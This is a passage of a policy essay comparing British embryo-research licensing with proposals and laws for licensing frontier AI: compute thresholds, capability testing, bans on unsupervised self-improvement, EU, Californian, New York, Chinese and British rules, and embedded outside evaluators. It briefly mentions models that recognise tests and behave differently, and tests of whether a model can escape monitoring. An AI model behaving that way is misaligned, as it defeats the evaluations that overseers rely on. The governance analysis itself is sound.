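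The German law has severely restricted embryologists there, who cannot do any of what Niakan's team did in London. But if success is measured by stability, the German law has also succeeded. It gave opponents of embryo research most of what they wanted, and it has lasted through more than three decades of changing governments. Ipsos did not include Germany in its 2026 survey, but the Italian results suggest that a ban does not by itself turn the public against the research.

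### Canada builds a regulator and closes it

Canada set out to do roughly what Britain had done. In 1989 it appointed a royal commission on new reproductive technologies, led by the geneticist Patricia Baird. Its members quarrelled, and the government dismissed four of them in 1991. The commission's 1993 report proposed a national body to license fertility clinics and embryo research. Several bills failed before Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004, more than ten years after the report. Britain had taken six years to turn Warnock's report into law.

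The Act made some practices crimes, including cloning, paying a surrogate mother, and keeping an embryo in the laboratory beyond fourteen days. Others, such as IVF and most embryo research, would need a licence from a new agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, which the government created in 2006.

Quebec objected that the provinces, which run Canadian health care, should regulate medical treatment and research. In December 2010 the Supreme Court largely agreed. Eight judges split evenly, and the ninth, Thomas Cromwell, took a position between the two groups. The court struck down most of the licensing provisions, but the main prohibitions stood because Quebec had not challenged them.

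By then the agency had spent nearly five years waiting for the health department to write the regulations it needed, and had never issued a licence. Several board members had resigned. The government announced the agency's closure in the 2012 budget and gave its remaining duties to the health department.

Canadian embryo research continued. Scientists who take federal grants have to follow national ethical guidelines, and a specialist committee reviews their stem cell work. Everyone, whatever their funding, must obey the criminal prohibitions, which carry up to ten years in prison. Even without the agency, the law was enforced at least once. In 2013, after a police investigation, a surrogacy consultant pleaded guilty to offences that included paying surrogates and was fined C$60,000.

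The agency's closure caused no great public outcry. Most of the conflict in Canada had been over payment for surrogacy and the powers of the provinces, and embryo research had played a small part. The muted reaction could mean that Canadians were content with criminal limits and conditions on grants, or equally that few of them knew the agency had existed.

### Other explanations for British calm

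Religion is the obvious alternative explanation for public trust in Britain's system. Opposition to embryo research in America grew out of the anti-abortion movement, which has great influence in the Republican Party. Britain's anti-abortion groups are smaller, and no major party depends on them. Church of England bishops have chaired an inquiry into stem cell research and sat on HFEA licence committees, so part of the religious establishment worked inside the system. But weak religious politics cannot fully explain what the law permits, since Germany is hardly more devout than Britain and chose a ban.

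Free votes probably also helped. Because the British parties let MPs vote their consciences, voters had little reason to see embryo research as a Labour or a Conservative cause. In America, presidents' decisions on stem cells followed party lines closely enough that an election could change the rules. But Germany also lets members of the Bundestag vote freely on such questions, so free votes may keep the debate civil without determining its outcome.

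IVF is popular, and patients have reason to welcome research that might improve it. In 2023 about one British birth in 32 followed IVF. Most people now know somebody who has been through treatment, so laboratory embryos seem less alien than they did in 1984. Americans like IVF too, as the haste of Alabama's legislators showed, but they still fought over stem cells. The popularity of IVF may explain why approval is rising in both countries, but it explains less well why only Britain has had little conflict.

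Finally, few British laboratories work on human embryos, and few people outside the field see the work. Campaigners have no photographs as shocking as those of a monkey in a restraining chair. If embryo research had taken place in every university and pharmaceutical company, the HFEA might have had a much harder time earning public trust.

All these conditions existed in Britain alongside the HFEA, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A country with strong religious parties and a body like the HFEA would be a useful comparison, but such a country might never have created one.

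### Violence against licensed laboratories

Animal research is the clearest evidence that licensing does not always prevent violent opposition. Britain had been licensing experimenters for over a century when the worst attacks happened. In 1999 activists began a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company in Cambridgeshire that tests products on animals for other firms. They targeted its staff, suppliers, bankers and insurers. In 2001 masked attackers beat the managing director outside his home.

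Cambridge University abandoned plans for a primate research centre in January 2004, partly because of security costs. Later that year the contractor building Oxford's new animal laboratory pulled out. Activists also stole the remains of an elderly woman from a Staffordshire churchyard because her relatives bred guinea pigs for research, and the family gave up the business.

All of these laboratories and breeders needed a Home Office licence. The activists regarded the licences as permission to torture, so stricter inspection would not have satisfied them. Parliament responded in 2005 by making it a specific crime to interfere with the contracts of animal research organisations, and the police put far more effort into catching the people responsible. In 2009 a court sent seven leaders of the Huntingdon campaign to prison for four to eleven years. The attacks declined sharply, although the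 licensing system had barely changed.

The campaign against animal laboratories probably had more to do with the animals, whose suffering people can see, and with the tactics of a particular movement than with the design of the licensing system. Under animal licensing, officials decide in private, lay members have no vote, and the law sets few absolute limits. The HFEA does better on all three counts, and British embryo laboratories have faced no such campaign. But neither have American embryo laboratories, which have no national regulator.

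The violence is also a poor guide to wider opinion. A few dozen determined people can close a guinea pig farm in a country where two-thirds of adults accept medical research on animals. Those few dozen did not regard the Home Office as legitimate, but most campaigners against animal experiments used petitions, lawsuits and elections, as opponents of embryo research do.

### Which came first?

A licensing body could earn trust through its record, or the promise of licensing might be enough. House of Commons votes provide a rough check, because MPs voted on embryo research both before and after the HFEA was set up. In 1990, 65 per cent of those voting supported research. In December 2000, after nine years of licensing, 68 per cent voted to extend it to stem cells. In 2008, 66 per cent voted against banning human–animal embryos. The share reached 75 per cent only in 2015, when the vote was on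 mitochondrial donation, a treatment, rather than on research.

The questions and the MPs differed, but support should have grown by more than three points in the HFEA's first decade if its record had won over many doubters. Most of the acceptance in Parliament existed before the HFEA opened. Causation may even have run mainly the other way, with Parliament creating the HFEA to supervise research it was already prepared to accept.

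Licensing was still relevant to the 1990 result, because MPs approved research under licence. Kenneth Clarke used the promise of a strong authority to answer fears about where the research would lead. Some MPs might have voted for a ban if the alternative had been research without regulation, but they were never asked to choose between the two, so we don't know how many would have.

One of Jackson's examples suggests that official permission alone does not earn public trust. She recalls that trust in science collapsed after genetically modified foods arrived in Britain without public consultation. A law passed in the same month as the embryo Act already required government consent to release a genetically modified crop. Companies had obtained permission, but the public still rejected the food. Embryo research had first gone through six years of open argument, which may have mattered more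 than the licences.

To measure how licensing affects trust, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after a regulator began work, both in that country and in a similar country without one. The polls and dialogues on embryos don't provide this comparison. They can show that British people who learn about the HFEA tend to like it and prefer it to letting scientists police themselves, but not what Britain would have been like without it. Canada doesn't provide it either. It closed its regulator and kept its criminal limits, but the agency had never granted a licence and so had no chance to earn the trust that its closure might have destroyed.

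## What would a frontier AI licence apply to?

The HFEA licenses a research project, ONR licenses a site, and the Home Office licenses the person, the project and the place separately. In each case, an inspector has somewhere to visit. A frontier AI model is a large file. A company spends months producing it, tries it out on its own staff and can then copy it as often as it likes. A law that forbids work on such models without permission has to specify which step needs permission and where any statutory limit lies.

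*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licensing the deployment of frontier AI and possibly its development. It defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put the public at severe risk, and acknowledges that this is too imprecise for a regulation. The word "could" is the main problem, because a regulator has to decide who needs a licence before anyone knows what a model can do.

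### Six things to license

| What needs the licence | What an inspector could observe | When | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Spending, security, safety procedures | At any time | Small or foreign developers |
| The data centre | Buildings, chips, use of electricity | Before it opens and while it runs | Training split among small sites; copies that run elsewhere |
| The training run | Planned and actual number of operations | Before and during training | Efficient models below the threshold; later improvements |
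| The finished model | Results of tests | After training | Abilities that the tests miss |
| Internal deployment | Records of what the model does inside the company | From its first use by staff | Uses that the company does not record, or mislabels |
| Public release | The product or the published files | At the end | Everything the developer did earlier |

Data centres are the closest thing AI has to a nuclear site. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. But a few chips are enough to run the model, so a licence for large sites would not cover a stolen copy run at a small one. Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips were training a new model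 or answering customers' questions, which is hard to find out without intrusive monitoring.

The developer is easier to hold responsible. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the law required a licence from anyone spending $1 billion a year, for example, it would not have covered Anthropic in 2023, but Anthropic now spends at about forty times that rate. Spending is a rough guide to risk, since much of it pays for serving customers, but a company could not easily conceal spending of $40 billion a year.

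A licence for the developer would not be enough by itself. The Home Office does not let a licensed scientist run any experiment they like, and an AI company with good procedures could still train a dangerous model. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two permissions for each large model, based on how the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft. To get the first, the developer would describe the model, its expected abilities, the training timetable and the security measures before training began. To get the second, the trained model would have to pass agreed tests before deployment. The first permission would let the regulator refuse before a dangerous model existed, though the regulator would have to rely on a forecast of what the model could do.

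### Release comes too late

A licence required only for public release would be the simplest to enforce, because release is hard to keep secret. But it would not cover internal deployment. In December 2026 Anthropic published data on three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best one it sold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If only release needed a licence, a company could keep using models like these to write code and run experiments without one. Salvador lists such unsanctioned use among the main challenges for any approval system.

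Outsiders can learn about internal use only with the company's help. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, assesses what Anthropic had written about the danger of AI automating AI research. For this review, METR needed a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of the underlying evidence, such as Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public. METR had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation, but a regulator could demand such evidence by law.

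Refusing a licence for a finished model does not get rid of it. An HFEA inspector can check that a laboratory has destroyed an embryo, but Barnett argues that it may be impossible to prove to another country that no copy of a model survives. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

Open-weight models weaken a release licence further. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi came out on 4 November. The Home Office normally takes up to 40 working days, or 56 calendar days, to assess an animal experiment. If an AI regulator took as long to assess a closed model, a rival that anyone could download might come out about a week after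 the licence was granted. If the regulator refused the licence, people would wait only two or three months for a similar model, and no company could monitor its use or switch it off.

The research group Epoch AI puts the gap at four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. Open-weight models can still do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes.

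A release licence could still help in two ways. Even a few months' delay gives software companies time to fix weaknesses. Keeping a closed model off the market might also slow developers who train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. But a regulator would get more warning by licensing training or internal deployment. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead over open-weight models longer than it appears from the public figures.

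### What made fourteen days workable

Whichever step needs the licence, Parliament might also want a limit that the regulator could not waive. The 14-day rule is the obvious model. An inspector can check it by comparing the label on a dish with a calendar. The limit also left a margin before the embryo's nervous system starts to form, and scientists gave up nothing by accepting it in the 1980s, because no laboratory could yet grow an embryo for that long.

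The fourteen-day limit had another advantage that nobody in 1984 needed to mention. The pace of human embryo development doesn't change from year to year, so a fourteen-day embryo in 2016 was at the same stage as one in 1984. A limit in days depends on that regularity, which is missing both in embryo models, which have no comparable starting point, and in AI models.

### Counting operations

Of the possible limits on AI, a limit on training compute most resembles the 14-day rule, because operations can be counted just as days can. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and can keep a running total. The law could require permission for any run above 10²⁶ operations, or forbid such runs altogether. In 2024, when Salvador was writing, no model had yet reached the reporting threshold in an American executive order, so the threshold, like the 14-day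 rule, imposed almost no burden at first.

But 10²⁶ operations buy a more capable model each year, as researchers find better methods of training. To estimate how much better, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* from three families of models, each of which Meta had trained by a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. For the same capability, ln *F* can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since *e*^1.77 is about 6, developers need roughly a sixth as many operations each year to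 get the same result.

Ho and colleagues stress that this is very uncertain, and give a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which differed a good deal among the three families. The rate may also depend on the size of the model, but they did not have the data to test this. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ today.

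| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

On the middle estimate, a developer two years from now could reproduce a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with less than 3 per cent of the compute, so a licence that began at 10²⁶ operations would not apply.

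Compute thresholds have already started to miss advanced models. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need, 机器之心 reported. A regulator who relied on public estimates would therefore have had the wrong compute figures as well as the wrong threshold. The 14-day rule still stops embryologists who are able to culture embryos for longer, whereas an AI developer can build more capable models without reaching a compute limit.

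Developers can also improve a model after its training compute has been counted. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing legal thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. A model that can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best, might need only 10²⁴ training operations to do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. Developers can also avoid a threshold by fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the original, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted".

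The day after Kaplan's disclosure, a forum contributor worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that it was very bad news for any international agreement based on monitoring compute. Another replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. Those figures are guesses, but the reply is sound for the moment. A compute threshold can still separate the few companies that might build something dangerous from the thousands that could not, which is how Anderljung and colleagues proposed to use it. That makes it a reasonable first filter, though it would be a poor statutory limit.

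### Measuring what a model can do

Parliament could instead base the limit on what models can do, for example by forbidding the release of a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a limit directly addresses the harms people fear, and better training methods do not undermine it.

Such abilities are much harder to measure than days. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. Suppose that 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 30 succeed with it. The success rate doubles, but a difference this size could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standards, the testers would need about 200 people in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent reliably. They would need more to detect a smaller effect, and would have to repeat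 the trial for each new model.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is also more informative than one that finds none. If novices succeed because of the model, it clearly has the ability. If they fail, the testers may have asked the wrong questions, or users may later find better ones and connect the model to new tools. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their assessments after deployment. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a reassuring result may only show how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

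Ho and colleagues note that most capability tests become too easy within a few years of their introduction, and sometimes within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Combining many tests into an index keeps the scores useful for longer, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such index has a proper unit. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, whereas a gain of one point may mean a large improvement in one part of an index and a trivial one in another. Parliament could hardly be as confident in forbidding models that score above 170 points as it was in forbidding research on embryos beyond fourteen days.

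In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler metric, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. He proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss is a single number, and it avoids the main problem with counting operations because it reflects better methods as well as more compute.

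But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later stages of training. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Companies also calculate loss on different collections of text, so their figures aren't comparable. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that this could create its own safety problems.

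Unlike the 14-day rule, a capability limit would also come late for some dangers. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build weapons. A law requiring proof that a model lacked this ability might have banned products already on sale.

### Banning an activity

The 1990 Act bans some uses of embryos outright, such as putting one into an animal, which an inspector can recognise without measuring anything. An AI law could similarly ban recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Kaplan says this must not happen, so at least one leading company agrees with the aim.

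It is hard to say when automated AI research has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, but supervision varies in degree, and an engineer who approves a hundred changes an hour is not overseeing very much. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so a regulator would also need an independent way to check it.

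In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that a slowdown would restrict. They want a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies could not get round by relabelling their projects. They conclude that no exact boundary is possible and that the law should err towards counting harmless work as restricted. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This makes the definition easier to apply, but a small experiment can lead to a much more efficient way of training large models.

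In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to make the restriction measurable. Each company would record every job its chips ran and publish the share devoted to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts this share from 66 to 20 per cent. They admit that basic records would not be reliable if a company were determined to cheat. Stronger audits would be far more intrusive than checking the label on a laboratory dish, but Dean and Larsen think they could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

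American law might also limit what a licence could cover. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to presume that a ban on publishing AI research is unconstitutional, unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think courts would probably uphold a requirement to hold a licence before training or releasing a model. So a ban would be legally safer if it applied to what companies do with their machines and left researchers free to publish.

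A narrow ban might be workable. The law could forbid companies to start a large training run without a named employee's approval, which an inspector could check for. The approval would not prove that the employee understood the plan, but the HFEA's "person responsible" has a similar role. No company has said publicly that it lets AI run its research unsupervised, so developers would give up little by accepting such a ban now. Embryologists also gave up little when they accepted the fourteen-day limit, but Anthropic's figures suggest that AI companies could reach their limit in a few years or less.

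### Moving the threshold, or licensing the company

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the number can change. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed starting regulation at 10²⁵ operations for large developers, according to McCandlish's comments in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the proposal to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal more credible, though a company of Anthropic's size can also afford regulation more easily than a small competitor.

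If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about fifteen months of progress. Somebody would have to lower the threshold again in early 2028, and repeatedly after that. Parliament has not found time to make the change to the fourteen-day limit that the HFEA recommended in 2024, so it would probably have to leave these cuts to the regulator. Alternatively, Parliament could write a formula into the Act, such as dividing the threshold by six each January. But if efficiency actually improved threefold a year, the law would soon cover many harmless models, and if it improved fiftyfold, the law would miss dangerous ones. Each cut would also bring more universities and small companies under the licence. Barnett expects compute-based controls to fail altogether eventually if progress continues, for instance because someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer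 chip.

Licensing the developer avoids much of this. Once a company needed a licence because of its size, the regulator could attach conditions to everything it did, however few operations a particular model took to train. The regulator could see internal models before release and inspect the records that a ban on unsupervised self-improvement would require. Anthropic's own alternative to a limit on loss would also involve oversight of the company. It would place independent evaluators inside the company and combine tests of a model's final abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of the share of research that AI does.

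It is therefore best to license the developer and require separate permission for its largest training runs and for the internal deployment of its strongest models. A compute threshold could determine which runs need permission, provided the regulator could lower it quickly. A narrow ban on unsupervised self-improvement would be a better statutory limit than any cap on the number of computing operations.

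Such a licence would still not cover a small company that fine-tuned an open-weight model into something dangerous, because the company might never spend enough to need one. It would not cover developers abroad either. A British Act could not have required Kimi's developer to get permission before publishing a model from China, and once British users had downloaded the model, it would have been too late to license its release.

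## What AI licensing has been proposed, and what has become law?

No law in Britain, the European Union or the United States yet requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. AI companies once seemed to support licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that ignored safety standards. Since then, legislators have mostly passed laws that require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Some companies have also given outside evaluators access, on terms that the companies largely set.

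### Early schemes

Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal two months after Altman spoke. They treated licensing as the strongest of several ways to enforce safety standards. Governments would first need experts to write the standards, and would need developers to register and report what they were building. A supervisor could then penalise companies that broke the standards, or the law could go further and require a licence. The first standards would require developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release on the results, and watch for new dangers afterwards.

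Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a reader might suspect that the licence would keep out smaller competitors. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a year of testing more easily than a start-up can.

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Their milder bill of September 2025 would have made developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. It would have banned release only by companies that refused to cooperate, so a model that did badly in the tests could still have gone on sale.

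ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to use licensing to prevent the most powerful models from being built, whereas the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues would let a developer go ahead with a powerful model once it had shown the model was safe enough. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for twenty years. Operators of large data centres would need one licence, and developers would need another for each large training run. Developers would have to apply again before putting an approved model to a use that greatly increased its abilities. The plan would also ban some work by statute, including AI that improves other AI.

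### One model's path to approval

The fullest account of how a licence might work in practice is Salvador's *Certified Safe*, with its separate permissions for training and deployment.

Suppose a company plans a training run that will cost $1 billion. The regulator can refuse permission before training starts if the company's security is too weak for the abilities it expects the model to have. After training, the evidence comes from experiments on the model. The burden is on the company to prove that the model is safe enough, as it is on a drug company with a new medicine. Monitoring continues after release.

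Salvador's scheme differs from the laws now in force mainly in where it places the burden of proof. Under the scheme, a licensing body would have had to decide whether the extra safeguards on the models that worried their own developers in 2025 were good enough, and to keep those models off the market if it could not tell.

Salvador lists five main problems with the scheme: it is hard to specify what must be shown about a model, it is hard to get reliable results from the experiments, companies might deploy models without permission, harmless models might get stuck in the process, and the scheme might cost too much. A pill stays the same after approval, but an AI developer can connect an approved model to new tools the following week. This is presumably why ControlAI wants a further licence for major changes of use.

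### Principles, tests and examiners

Lighter schemes create a regulator but no licence. In March 2025 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a bill to create a British AI Authority. The Authority would have coordinated existing regulators and promoted principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. No single body coordinates the many British regulators that deal with some of the harms from AI, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The bill would not have required anyone to get the Authority's approval for a frontier model.

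Jonas Schuett and colleagues made a more detailed case for principles in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They wanted governments to begin with broad duties and close supervision, then write more specific rules as regulators learned what worked. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly asks operators for "adequate arrangements". The approach suits a technology that changes every few months, but it needs inspectors who understand the technology well enough to argue with the companies, and few governments have many.

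By late 2026 some large companies wanted compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release and to make this mandatory by law. It also suggests debating whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, and calls for governments to require developers to secure their systems. Neither proposal necessarily amounts to a licence, because developers could be required to undergo a test without having to pass it.

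An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear safety. Government scientists and security agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. A common scale would be useful even without licensing, because each developer now decides for itself when a model is dangerous.

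### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York have passed the main Western laws on frontier models.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Yes, on the EU market |
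| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers, much as in California | Similar to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours | No |

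The EU AI Act comes closest to a licence. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets the compute threshold. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also send the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. They can release the model without waiting for the Commission to respond, whereas a researcher needs the HFEA's approval before starting work.

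California's law goes further in one respect, requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024.

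California's threshold may already be too high, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. The duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to them. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

New York's legislature originally voted to ban companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would have judged the risk themselves and been held accountable afterwards, so this would not have been a licence either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording closer to California's law. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

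China has gone further than any of them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice this is close to a licence, because companies have had to wait for clearance before launching. But the assessment mostly covers what a chatbot will say, including about politics, and the rules exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. China's system, though strict, therefore hardly addresses the dangers Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

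### Britain's cyber bill

The UK has no law specifically about frontier AI. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is mainly about protecting essential services from attack. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October 2026 to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. The government would set the details later in regulations, after consulting the industry.

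Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its models or require it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith complains that ministers introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it.

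On this reading, the clause would create powers of inspection, but developers would still not need permission to train or release a model. Smith's complaint about the procedure is strong whatever the merits of the powers. Parliament debated embryo research for six years before it created the HFEA, and opponents had every chance to make their case. If ministers gain power over AI companies in an afternoon, opponents will have less reason to accept how ministers use it.

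### Washington and the Constitution

American federal policy has moved away from compulsory reporting. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws he considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling. Federal experts test some models before release, but by agreement with the developers, so Microsoft was still asking for a legal requirement in December 2026.

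A federal licensing requirement would also have to survive legal challenges. Mark and Scher think it probably could, but free speech protections might still pose a problem, especially for open-weight models, because publishing a model's weights as a file of numbers looks a lot like publishing a document.

One precedent for licensing AI models is the licence the US government required in the 1990s to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the scheme unlawfully restrained speech in advance. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the larger panel never decided the question. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a law against distributing code that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the law targeted what the code did and only incidentally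 restricted what it expressed. A licence for dangerous models would have a better chance in court if Congress likewise justified it by what the models can do.

If judges did treat the release of a model as speech, they would impose conditions on the regulator. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor decided quickly, had to prove that a film was unprotected, and either granted the licence or went promptly to court. Approval regulation is almost the reverse, because the company has to prove its case and the regulator can wait until it does. The Court has also struck down licensing rules that leave officials too much discretion, so a test as vague as "safe enough" would risk being struck down too.

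Other parts of the Constitution affect who could run such a system and how. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), judges have wanted clear authority from Congress before an agency makes rules of great economic importance, so a president could hardly create a licence by reinterpreting an old statute. Surprise inspections are also a problem, because in 2015 the Supreme Court named only four industries so closely regulated that inspectors can search a business without a warrant or giving it a chance to seek review first: alcohol, guns, mines and car scrapyards. Congress would therefore probably have to make consent to inspection a condition of the AI licence.

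Protecting the regulator from the president would also be hard. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two dismissed members of independent agencies out of their posts while their lawsuits continued. Licensing is still possible, since the United States has licensed nuclear reactors for seventy years, but AI licensing is more open to challenge on free-speech grounds than reactor licensing.

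### Who can redact what

Outside evaluators already see a good deal of what happens inside the leading companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work on the premises. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

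OpenAI described its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. Each agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently. Before publication, OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

The right to redact matters as much as the right to publish, because the company initially decides what counts as confidential. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted "a lot of the evidence" in an evaluator's account of how it uses AI to keep AI safe. He published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Companies have real secrets, including security details that would help an attacker, but a reader of the published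 report cannot tell whether a redaction protects such a secret or spares the company embarrassment. A regulator could settle this by reading the full version and ruling on each redaction.

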